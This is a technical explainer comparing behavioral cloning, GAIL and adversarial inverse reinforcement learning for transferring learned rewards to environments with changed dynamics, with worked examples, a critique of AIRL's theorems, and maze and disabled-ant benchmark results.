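# Inverse reinforcement learning and behavioral cloning compared when the environment changes

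## Copying a policy, recovering a reward, and what a change of dynamics does to each

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a robot or a program, learns a task from examples of someone else doing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. For example, a good driver can easily demonstrate good driving, but it is hard to write a formula that scores good driving and leaves no loophole for a machine to exploit. The examples are called demonstrations, and the human or machine that supplies them is called the demonstrator or expert.

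The two main ways to use demonstrations are behavioral cloning and inverse reinforcement learning. Behavioral cloning fits a rule that maps each situation to the action the demonstrator took there. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the actions to infer a reward, a numerical score under which those actions make sense, and then looks for the behavior that scores best. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A clone learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but it has no examples to copy at intersections the expert never visited. An inverse method might infer that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and a planner can apply that preference on streets that appear in no demonstration.

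Demonstrations are often recorded where it is convenient, not where the result will be used. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers recorded on a closed test track to train a car for city streets. The source environment is where the demonstrations are recorded, and the target environment is the changed environment where the result has to work. The argument for recovering a reward is that drivers want much the same things on the track and in the city, even where the correct steering differs. Whether this argument holds depends on what the recovered reward contains, which takes a little notation to explain.

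### States, rewards and advantages

Researchers usually write these problems as Markov decision processes. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) defines such a process as having five parts. A state s describes the situation at one moment, such as a position in a maze or the angles of a robot's joints. An action a is one of the agent's options. The dynamics T give the next state s′, or the probability of each next state, from the current state and action alone. The reward r is a number that the agent receives at each step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

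A policy π is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out the three standard quantities for judging one. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them,

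A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

and it measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy normally achieves from that state. Under an optimal policy the best action has advantage 0 and every worse action a negative one.

Q is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the state the action leads to, so advantages, which are computed from Q, depend on the dynamics. If the dynamics change, the old advantages may be wrong.

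### Three methods

Behavioral cloning is supervised learning. The engineer collects the demonstrator's state-action pairs, chooses a model such as a neural network, and adjusts its parameters θ until its actions match, for instance by minimizing the sum of −log π_θ(a|s) over the recorded pairs. The method uses neither a reward nor the dynamics. Its best-known weakness is covariate shift, in which small errors lead the clone into states that the demonstrator rarely or never visited, where it makes larger errors that take it further still from the demonstrations. Gammelli and colleagues describe remedies in which the expert labels the states that the clone actually reaches. Covariate shift can make a clone fail even when the environment stays the same. A change of dynamics is a separate problem, because it can make even a perfect copy of the demonstrator's policy fail.

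Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning starts from a demonstrator who prefers better paths without being perfectly consistent about it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each path ζ by its feature counts f_ζ (miles of highway, number of left turns), let the path's reward be a weighted sum θ·f_ζ, and make its probability proportional to the exponential of that reward:

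P(ζ|θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely. A path with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. Learning means choosing the weights θ that maximize the total log-probability of the demonstrated paths, and the gradient turns out to be simple: the demonstrator's average feature counts minus the model's. If real drivers cover more highway miles than the model predicts, the weight on highway miles goes up. Where actions have random outcomes, the formula also multiplies in the probability of each transition, so the calculation keeps the dynamics apart from the reward. That separation is what gives the method a chance of putting some of the behavior down to preference and the rest to circumstance.

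Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone should bother with the reward. They proved that inverse reinforcement learning with no regularization, followed by reinforcement learning on its output, gives a policy that visits the same state-action pairs as the demonstrator, with the same discounted frequencies. If that is the destination, there is a shorter road. Their method, GAIL, trains a classifier D to separate the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, and trains the policy π to fool it. Both work on one expression,

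E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π),

which training pushes up by adjusting D and down by adjusting π. H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and λ sets how much that counts. Each round runs the current policy, updates the classifier, and then moves the policy a small step toward pairs that the classifier takes for the demonstrator's.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, training and testing in the same environment. On the humanoid task, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while behavioral cloning never got above 60 percent of expert performance. But cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a simple reaching task.

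However, GAIL does not produce a reusable reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out that once the policy has fully succeeded, the classifier outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so its output cannot guide a new policy. GAIL is therefore a way of copying a policy, though often a stronger one than cloning.

Ho and Ermon's theorem also suggests that if an explicit reward only reproduces the demonstrator's behavior in the source environment, the main reason to recover one is to use it in another environment.

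### The three-way comparison

The experiment that tests this has a fairly standard form, and Fu and colleagues supply a good template. They train an expert on a true reward, record its demonstrations in the source environment, and hide the true reward from the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. Then they change the environment and score three policies in the target, all by the true reward:

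- the copied policy, which runs unchanged (policy transfer);
- a new policy, which they train in the target on the recovered reward (re-optimization);
- the oracle, which they train in the target on the true reward.

The other two scores are hard to interpret without the oracle's. If the oracle also does badly, the target environment may be too hard or the training algorithm too weak, and the recovered reward may not be the cause. If the copied policy already scores close to the oracle, the change was too mild to be a useful test. The comparison is informative when the copied policy scores low and the oracle scores high, and the re-optimized policy may then score between them or below both. Even then, the two methods are not on quite equal terms, because only re-optimization involves practice or planning in the target environment.

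Experimenters use "a changed environment" to mean quite different things. The simplest change is to the layout, as in Fu and colleagues' maze, where the agent must go around a wall on the left during training and on the right at test time. Fu and colleagues also change the body, by training a simulated four-legged "ant" to run and then disabling and shrinking two of its front legs. A change of physics keeps the layout and body but alters the effects of actions, through friction or gravity in a simulator or through new transition probabilities in a small abstract problem. Formally, these are all changes of dynamics, meaning that the same action in the same state now leads somewhere else.

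Changing the goal or the road graph is only loosely a change of dynamics. Ziebart and colleagues treat each taxi trip as a slightly different decision process with its own destination. The part of the reward that depends on the destination changes from trip to trip, but they assume that the weights on road features, which are the part worth learning, stay the same. A different city replaces the entire graph, including its states. A table that lists an action for each intersection is then useless, and only a policy or reward based on road features can transfer. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of the field, warns that even a reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference. It may instead capture the opportunities one city happens to offer, its congestion, or even sensor artifacts.

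The theory mostly covers simpler cases. Hao and colleagues assume that the source and target share states, actions and the true reward, but differ in their dynamics and possibly in the discount factor and the amount of randomness in the optimal policy. The assumption of shared states and actions fits less well when the body changes, because the same joint angle on a shrunken leg does not describe quite the same situation. It can fail completely when the expert is a human and the learner is a robot, since Gammelli and colleagues note that the robot may be unable to execute some of the demonstrated actions.

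### Why demonstrations never settle the reward

Even unlimited, flawless demonstrations fit many rewards. The simplest example, which Ziebart and colleagues mention, is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. The maximum-entropy model rules out this reward but still leaves others that fit. Under that model, an agent with zero reward would take every path with equal probability, which real demonstrators do not do.

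The most important family has its origin in engineering practice. Designers often add hints to a reward to speed up learning, such as a bonus for getting nearer to the goal, and careless hints can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and replace the reward by

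r̂(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping, and it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second step, discounted by γ, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The same cancellation continues along the path until only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so no choice of actions can affect it. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

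The theorem limits what inverse reinforcement learning can recover. Because shaping never changes the optimal behavior, that behavior contains no information about shaping, and an algorithm given only the behavior may return the true reward plus a shaping term derived from any potential.

Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity in the reward harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Ambiguity from shaping is therefore harmless for finding an optimal policy in the source environment. Whether it is harmless for finding one in a target environment depends on how the algorithm represents the reward.

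### Left and right

A simple example has three states: a start state A, a goal and a pit. From A, the action "left" leads to the goal, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and "right" leads to the pit, which gives 0 forever. A itself gives no reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the goal has a value of 10 and the pit has a value of 0. Going left from A reaches the goal one step later, so A has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the expert always goes left. The advantage of left at A is 9 − 9 = 0, and the advantage of right is 0 − 9 = −9. There is no choice to make in the goal or the pit, so all advantages there are 0.

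In the changed environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped, so left leads to the pit and right leads to the goal. The table shows what happens at A with a cloned policy and with a planner that knows the new dynamics. The planner uses one of three rewards, all of which fit the expert's behavior in the source environment.

| At A, after the swap | Planner's total for left | Planner's total for right | Choice | True return |
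|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | – | – | left | 0 |
| Planner, source advantages as the reward | 0 | −9 | left | 0 |
| Planner, state-only reward (goal 1, all else 0) | 0 | 9 | right | 9 |
| Planner, state-only reward plus γV(s′) − V(s) | −9 | 0 | right | 9 |

The clone fails because it repeats the actions it learned under the old dynamics. The planner that uses the advantages as its reward also fails, even though it has a correct model of the new dynamics and plans without error. Its reward penalizes the action "right" by 9, which made sense only when right led to the pit.

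The last row uses potential shaping, with the source environment's values V as the potential. V is 10 at the goal, 0 at the pit and 9 at A. After the swap, going left from A leads to the pit and gives a shaped reward of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9. Going right leads to the goal and gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. Every later step adds 0, so the planner correctly goes right. The source values happen to be correct after the swap too, but the shaping terms would cancel for any values.

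In the source environment, before the swap, the shaped reward is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for going left and 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 for going right. These values equal the advantages, so the rewards in the second and fourth rows agree on every step that can occur in the source, and no recording made there could distinguish them. The reward that includes the next state gives −9 for landing in the pit, so when the actions trade places, it gives −9 for going left. In the reward on state and action alone, the algorithm has already filled in the next state from the source dynamics, so going right still gets −9. Fu and colleagues make the general point that folding the shaping into a reward r(s,a) gives r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s), where T is the old dynamics, and that under new dynamics this expression may no longer be a potential shaping of any reward.

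They call the advantage a heavily entangled reward, meaning that it depends on the source dynamics. A reward is disentangled over a set of dynamics if it yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics in the set.

The failure in the second row is not specific to the three-state example. Under an optimal policy, no action has an advantage above 0, and the demonstrator's actions have an advantage of exactly 0. If these advantages are used as the reward, an agent that copies the demonstrator in every state collects a total of 0, and no policy can collect more under any dynamics. Re-optimizing on the source advantages therefore amounts to behavioral cloning with more computation. An unconstrained maximum-entropy method recovers the advantages as its reward, because in that model the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities equals the advantage (in a version that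 includes an entropy bonus).

Suppose the change is less extreme than a full swap, so that left leads to the goal with probability p and to the pit otherwise, with the odds reversed for right. Left is then worth 9p and right 9(1 − p), so the clone and the entangled planner both still choose correctly for any p above one half. They do worse than the state-only planner only when the change alters which action is best. In an experiment with p = 0.8, every method would tie, and it would be impossible to tell from the results which of them had learned the goal.

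### Two further ways to go wrong

Letting the reward depend on the next state keeps potential shaping harmless under new dynamics, but it creates another ambiguity. In the source, going left from A never leads to the pit, so a reward of 100 for the transition "A, left, pit" is consistent with anything the expert could do there. After the swap, a planner using that reward would enter the pit to collect it. Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution for any change to the rewards of particular next states that keeps the expected reward of each state and action the same under the source dynamics. Transitions that cannot happen in the source don't affect that expectation, so their rewards can be anything. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the demonstrator, the data don't determine the reward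 precisely enough to guarantee the right optimal policy under different dynamics.

The same work proves that ordinary shaping stops being harmless if the discount factor changes. In the three-state world, with the actions back in their original places, let the potential be 2 at the pit and 0 elsewhere. Shaping then adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the reward for entering the pit and 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 for each step spent there. At γ = 0.9, the later losses add up to 1.8 after discounting and cancel the entry bonus exactly. At γ = 0.5, they add up to only 0.2, so the pit is worth 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 to the agent, against 1 for the goal, and the agent chooses the pit.

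One defense against the trouble with dynamics is to allow only rewards that depend on the current state. This works in the three-state world. Any state-only reward that makes left strictly better in the source must be higher at the goal than at the pit, so a planner with such a reward goes right after the swap. The reward cannot include a penalty for pressing "right" or a bonus for an impossible transition. However, it also cannot express a preference about actions themselves, such as a dislike of wasted effort. If the demonstrator had such a preference, the method must wrongly attribute it to states or leave it out.

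The other defense is to watch the expert in more than one environment. An expert who goes left before the swap and right after it cannot have wanted the action "left" for its own sake. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on earlier results that rewards transfer when the demonstrations span sufficiently different dynamics. They focus on choosing those dynamics, since expert time is expensive. Fu and colleagues had demonstrations from a single environment and used a state-only reward. Their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a classifier and a policy against each other, as GAIL does, but builds the classifier from a reward term and a separate shaping term, so that the shaping need not end up in the reward.

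## A maze with a moved wall: adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The modern comparison between copied policies and re-optimized rewards dates from the 2017 paper by Fu and colleagues that introduced AIRL. Until then, researchers usually judged an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm by training an agent on the recovered reward in the same environment the demonstrations came from. On the paper's project page, Fu, Luo and Levine liken this to testing on the training set, since a reward learned in a laboratory may have to work in a home. The paper presents an algorithm designed to recover rewards that still work in a new environment, theorems about when it should succeed, and three experiments in which the dynamics change.

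### A classifier with the policy inside it

AIRL keeps GAIL's contest between a classifier and a policy but changes how the classifier computes its answer. A network outputs a score f(s,a), and the classifier combines it with the probability that the current policy gives to the action:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

D is the estimated probability that the pair came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon's D runs the other way and is high for the learner's pairs.)

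Suppose that in some state the demonstrator goes left 88 percent of the time and the current policy 50 percent, and that both reach the state equally often. The most accurate classifier then outputs 0.88/(0.88 + 0.50) ≈ 0.64 for left and 0.12/(0.12 + 0.50) ≈ 0.19 for right. This requires f to equal log 0.88 for left and log 0.12 for right. The policy's training reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. This is about 0.57 for left and −1.43 for right, so the policy shifts toward left.

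Once the policy also goes left 88 percent of the time, D is 0.5 for both actions and the training reward is zero. In GAIL, nothing reusable then remains. In AIRL, f still equals log 0.88 for going left and log 0.12 for the other action, because the classifier's formula already accounts for the policy's probabilities.

The training loop has four steps, which repeat until the classifier does no better than chance:

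1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Train the classifier by logistic regression to separate the demonstrations from these recordings.
3. Compute log D − log(1 − D) for the recorded transitions.
4. Update the policy on that reward with any reinforcement learning method.

For the fourth step, Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. In the second step, they kept recordings from the previous 20 rounds among the classifier's negative examples. Without them, the score late in training would only have to separate the demonstrator from a policy that is already good, and the network might lose what it had learned about bad behavior. The reward would then be least reliable for bad behavior, which is where a new policy trained from scratch begins.

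An earlier design applied the same idea to entire trajectories instead of single steps. Fu and colleagues call it GAN-GCL (generative adversarial network guided cost learning) and implemented it as a baseline. Its estimates are noisy because each label covers a long sequence of actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, points out that AIRL's one-step classifier does not follow exactly from the trajectory version, because an exact classifier for single transitions would have to account for every history that could lead to them. Kang defends the shortcut on the grounds that it still gives the policy the right objective and the classifier a gradient of the right form.

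### Why the plain score is the advantage

In the maximum-entropy model, the demonstrator earns a bonus for randomness as well as the reward, and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a). The value of a state is V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over actions, and the probability of choosing an action is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). If left has a Q of 2 and right a Q of 0, V is log(e² + 1) ≈ 2.13 and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, as in the example above. The log probability of an action, log π(a|s), is therefore Q(s,a) − V(s), which is its advantage. So a score that can take any value for each state and action converges to the demonstrator's advantage.

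As explained earlier, re-optimizing on the source advantages only reproduces the demonstrator's old policy. The entropy bonus does not change this. With π_E for the demonstrator's policy and π for the new one, the expected reward plus bonus in each state is

Σ π(a|s) log(π_E(a|s) / π(a|s)).

This sum is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_E, whatever the dynamics.

### Splitting the score

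AIRL's remedy is to restrict the form of the score:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the reward that the engineer will use in the target environment, and h is a potential function that accounts for the shaping. Training fits both together.

The score cannot depend on the current state alone. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the classifier has to represent the advantage, which differs between actions in the same state. The term γh(s′) accounts for this difference through the state an action leads to, so the score doesn't need the action as an input.

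If the true reward r is state-only and the dynamics are deterministic, the true advantage has exactly this form, r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), so setting g = r and h = V is a perfect solution. The method is useful only if no other solution differs from this one in a way that matters.

To look for others, write g = r + δ and h = V + Δ, where δ and Δ are unknown errors. Substituting these into the score and cancelling leaves

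δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0

for every transition that can happen in the source. For a fixed s the first two terms are fixed, so Δ must have the same value at every state that s can lead to in one step.

Fu and colleagues need the dynamics to be decomposable to extend this to the whole environment, meaning that every state must be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If x is linked to y and y to z, then x is also linked to z. When the dynamics are decomposable, Δ equals a single constant c everywhere, and the equation gives δ = (1 − γ)c. The recovered g is then the true reward plus a constant, and the constant doesn't change the optimal policy in a task that never ends.

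The condition is easy to violate. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a grid in which every action moves the agent to an adjacent square. If the squares are colored like a checkerboard, every move takes the agent to a square of the other color, so no white square is linked to a black one.

With γ = 0.9, a false reward could differ from the true one by adding 0.9 on every black square and subtracting 1 on every white square. Each black bonus comes one step before a white penalty, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the two cancel. In the source environment, the change shifts the total discounted reward only by a fixed amount that depends on the starting square, so it doesn't affect which behavior is best. But if the target environment adds a "stay" action, an agent that stays on a black square collects an extra 0.9 per step, for a discounted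 total of 9, and may never go to the goal. This false reward is state-only, so the state-only restriction alone did not prevent the failure. If the source had included a "stay" action, all the squares would have been linked and the false reward would not have fitted the demonstrations.

The three-state world with the goal and the pit also fails the condition. Nothing leads back to the start state A, so A is linked to no other state and g(A) can be any number. Swapping left and right does not reveal the error, because the agent spends exactly one step at A either way, but a target environment that let the agent wait at A would reveal it.

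Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is less confident about standard benchmarks, and reports that its authors could not determine whether tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator or Atari games satisfy it. (A later analysis, *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), replaces decomposability with a condition on the rank of the transition matrix.)

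### What the positive theorems assume

Theorem 5.1 of Fu and colleagues gives conditions under which a recovered reward is disentangled, so that it yields the true reward's optimal policy under other dynamics too. It makes three assumptions:

- the true reward depends only on the state;
- the source dynamics are decomposable;
- the algorithm returns a state-only reward with the same optimal policy as the true one in the source.

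The conclusion is that the returned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

The third assumption is stronger than it may seem. "The same optimal policy" is meant in the maximum-entropy sense, so the two rewards must agree on the probability of every action, not just on which action is best. We can infer how much better left is from a demonstrator who goes left 88 percent of the time, but not from one who always goes left, which shows only that left is better.

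Theorem 5.1 does not include deterministic dynamics as an assumption, but the proof needs that assumption or a substitute for it. The proof shows that the expected potential of the next state is the same for every action, then concludes that all possible next states have equal potentials. This follows immediately when the dynamics are deterministic, but when transitions are random, only the average potentials have to be equal.

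In the extreme case, each state has a single action that may lead to any state. Every state is then linked to every other, so the dynamics are decomposable. But the demonstrator never has a choice, so the demonstrations carry no information about the reward. Kang adds the missing requirement that any potential whose expected next value is the same for all actions must be constant. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) derive general necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering a reward that does not depend on actions. They also prove that demonstrations in a second, sufficiently different environment can determine the reward even if it does depend on actions.

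The result about AIRL itself, that g equals the true reward and h the true value up to constants, explicitly assumes deterministic dynamics. It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which adversarial training does not guarantee. In practice nobody can check this directly, because the classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere at the optimum but also when it is too weak to find the remaining differences.

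### Must a transferable reward be state-only?

Theorem 5.2, a converse, states that a reward r′(s,a,s′) that is disentangled for all dynamics must be a function of the state alone. The appendix adds the assumption that the true reward is state-only. Without this assumption, any true reward that penalizes effort would be a counterexample, since every reward is trivially disentangled with respect to itself.

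The proof uses a small world with states S, A and B and no discounting. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. Returning to S earns 1 from A and −1 from B, so the optimal agent moves back and forth between S and A. Fu and colleagues then build a second reward that arrives one step earlier, giving 1 for taking a in S, −1 for taking b in S, and 0 for returning. Both rewards produce the same optimal policy in the original world. When the two actions are swapped, an agent trained on the second reward still takes a, which now leads to B, and earns −1 under the first reward on every round trip.

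The example is correct, but it covers only rewards that depend on the action. The theorem is also meant to rule out rewards that depend on the next state, and it fails for those. The second reward is a potential shaping of the first, with potentials 0 at S, 1 at A and −1 at B, except that Fu and colleagues attached the shaping to the actions. If they had attached it to the next state, as in the last row of the left-and-right table, the agent would take b after the swap, reach A, and do as well as before.

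The same holds in general. Take any true reward r(s) and any potential Φ that is not constant, and form

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The reward r′ adds ordinary potential shaping, so under any dynamics it only subtracts Φ(s) from the optimal Q and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It therefore meets the hypothesis of Theorem 5.2, but it depends on the next state, which the theorem rules out, so the theorem is false as Fu and colleagues worded it.

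None of this needed new mathematics, because the 1999 theorem of Ng and colleagues already covered every choice of dynamics, as Cao and colleagues note. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves the maximum-entropy version, and *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) relies on it to treat rewards that differ only by shaping as equivalent under transfer to new dynamics. But *f-IRL* (2020), which presents another inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, restates the theorem in its original form and refers readers to the original proof.

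A narrower version is true. If the true reward depends only on the state, then a recovered reward r′(s,a) that does not depend on the next state can be disentangled for all dynamics only if it does not depend on the action either. This follows from the case where all actions in a state have identical effects. An agent with the true reward is then indifferent between those actions, so the recovered reward must also make it indifferent to give the same policy. Since the actions lead to identical futures, their immediate rewards under r′ must be equal.

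When rewards may depend on the next state, the class of safe transformations is wider. It includes potential shaping and, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, positive rescaling with an added constant. The theory therefore supports a warning against shaping that has been tied to actions through the source dynamics, but not against shaping in general.

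AIRL's full score, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), is a state-only reward plus shaping. In an endless task with the same discount factor, training on the full score in the target environment therefore has the same optimal policy as training on g alone, however badly h was learned, provided the score uses the next states that the target actually produces. The protection comes from the form of the score rather than from discarding h, because a score of this form cannot add a bonus for an action or for a transition that never occurs in the source.

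### Sixteen states and a new transition matrix

Fu and colleagues first tested the method on environments with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition matrices. The agent always started in state 1 and received a reward of 1 for taking any action in state 0, so the true reward depended only on the state. With so few states, the team could store the reward as a table and compute optimal policies by soft value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each state until the values stop changing.

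AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant, while AIRL with a reward on states and actions recovered a shaped advantage. Fu and colleagues then sampled a new transition matrix and computed a new policy for each learned reward. The policy for the state-only reward was optimal, but the policy for the state-action reward did only marginally better than choosing actions uniformly at random.

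The theory predicts this poor score. Optimizing a reward equal to the advantage reproduces the demonstrator's old policy, and in an environment with unrelated transitions, the actions that used to lead to state 0 can now lead to any state. The test did not include a separate copied policy, but the state-action reward is roughly equivalent to one.

The success of the state-only reward is more interesting because the recovery theorem assumes deterministic transitions, while randomly drawn transition matrices would normally produce random ones. However, Kang's extra requirement is easy to meet here. Comparing the 4 actions gives 3 equations per state, or 48 in all, for only 16 unknown potentials. With random matrices, the only solutions are almost certainly those with the same potential in every state. An environment in which many actions have similar effects would be a harder test. The paper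 presents the transfer result as a learning curve, without a table of scores or a count of the environments it covers.

### The moved wall

The second experiment uses the maze mentioned earlier. A point moving toward a goal must pass a wall on the left in the source and on the right in the target, so an agent that repeats the old route runs into the wall.

Fu and colleagues learned rewards with state-only and state-action versions of AIRL and GAN-GCL, then trained a new policy on each reward in the changed maze. They compared these policies with a transferred GAIL policy and an oracle. The scores are means over five runs, and higher is better.

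| Method | Input to the recovered reward | Score in the changed maze |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, trained on the true reward | – | −8.45 |
| AIRL, re-optimized | state | −8.82 |
| GAIL, policy transferred | – | −29.9 |
| AIRL, re-optimized | state and action | −31.2 |
| GAN-GCL, re-optimized | state and action | −40.2 |
| GAN-GCL, re-optimized | state | −41.8 |

The copied policy did badly and the oracle did well, with about 21.5 points between them, so the change to the maze was large enough to be a useful test. Re-optimizing the state-only AIRL reward closed 98 percent of that gap. A plot of the learned reward shows little shaping, which is consistent with AIRL having learned where the goal was and not which way to go around the wall.

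But three of the four recovered rewards in the table did worse than the copied policy, so the table does not show that inverse reinforcement learning beats copying. The state-action AIRL reward came in slightly below the copied policy, at −31.2 against −29.9. The paper gives no spread across the five runs, so the 1.3-point difference may be noise, but there is no sign that recovering this reward helped. The agent could practice in the new maze, where the right-hand route was open, but according to Fu and colleagues the reward kept encouraging it to take the old path.

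The two AIRL rows make the cleanest comparison, because the algorithm is the same and only the input to the reward differs. Removing the action from that input raised the score by more than 22 points. (State-only AIRL also led the copied policy on the disabled ant, by 130.3 to −58.8, though there the oracle reached 315.5.)

GAN-GCL's results are harder to interpret. Its state-only version scored lowest of all, but that may not reflect on the restriction, because GAN-GCL also failed on ordinary benchmarks where nothing changed between training and testing. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it scored −670.7 against the expert's 1811.2. A method that cannot learn a usable reward in the source environment has nothing to transfer, whatever the reward depends on. GAN-GCL's classifier also had two layers, while AIRL's reward term g was linear, so GAN-GCL had more capacity to fit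 accidental details of the source.

The same benchmarks suggest that restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the environment stays the same. On the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1839.8 with a state-action reward but only 891.9 with a state-only one. The two versions scored similarly on the pendulum and the swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. Fu and colleagues do not explain the half-cheetah result, but one possible reason is that part of that task's true reward depends on the actions, which a state-only reward cannot express.

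The maze experiment used GAIL as its copying method and did not test behavioral cloning, so its result for copying strictly applies only to a transferred GAIL policy. GAIL practices in the source environment while it learns, so it usually corrects the small errors that carry a clone away from the demonstrations. But neither method learns anything about the new wall. A clone that had copied the demonstrator well would have headed for the same blocked opening, and it seems very unlikely that it could have come near −8.82.

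## The disabled ant and the attempts to repeat the result

Fu and colleagues also ran a harder test in which they changed the agent's body, which had stayed the same in the maze. Other teams have since reused this test to compare methods of recovering rewards. The agent is a four-legged "ant" that moves by applying torques to its joints. In the target environment, it has to run forward with its two front legs shrunk and disabled.

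The disabled ant can't run sideways as the healthy ant does. It has to turn to face the direction of travel and then crawl with its hind legs. An ant trained with AIRL's state-only reward learned this crawl, which appears in none of the demonstrations.

State-only AIRL scored 130.3 on the disabled ant, about two fifths of the oracle's 315.5. The transferred GAIL policy scored −58.8, although GAIL had come close to the expert on the healthy ant (1358.7 against 1537.9). Re-optimization therefore closed about half of the gap between the transferred GAIL policy and the oracle, compared with 98 percent in the maze.

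The other recovered rewards did not work. State-action AIRL scored −41.4, and the two versions of GAN-GCL scored −43.4 and −44.8. These scores are slightly better than the copied policy's, but according to Fu and colleagues none of these ants moved forward. The true reward in running tasks normally subtracts a penalty for large torques, so an ant that strains without moving forward can score below zero. A difference of 15 points between two such ants may only mean that one used larger torques.

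The torque penalty could also explain part of state-only AIRL's shortfall, since a reward that depends only on state cannot include it. Another possible cause is that a crawling ant passes through states that a running ant never visits, so the recovered reward has to extrapolate to them. Fu and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations.

### Empowerment and the price of effort

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame the torque penalty. They reran the maze and the ant, and found that ants trained on AIRL's state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps. They argue that a reward for robots has to depend on actions, because large torques are often undesirable or dangerous. AIRL's state-action reward transfers badly, so they looked for one that would transfer.

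Their method, empowerment-regularized AIRL (EAIRL), keeps AIRL's classifier but no longer lets the potential h take whatever values fit best. It ties the potential to a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much the agent's choice of action affects what happens next:

Φ(s) = max I(a; s′ | s).

I is the mutual information between the action and the next state, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in s. If two actions always lead to two different states, the next state reveals which action the agent took, and the empowerment is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If both actions lead to the same state, the empowerment is 0.

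Computing this maximum exactly is impractical for a robot like the ant, so EAIRL learns an approximation alongside the reward. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Train an inverse model q(a|s,s′) to guess each action from the states before and after it.
3. Adjust Φ(s) so that log π(a|s) + Φ(s) comes close to log q(a|s,s′).
4. Train the classifier, using r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as its score.
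5. Update the policy to fool the classifier, with a penalty for any mismatch left over from the third step.

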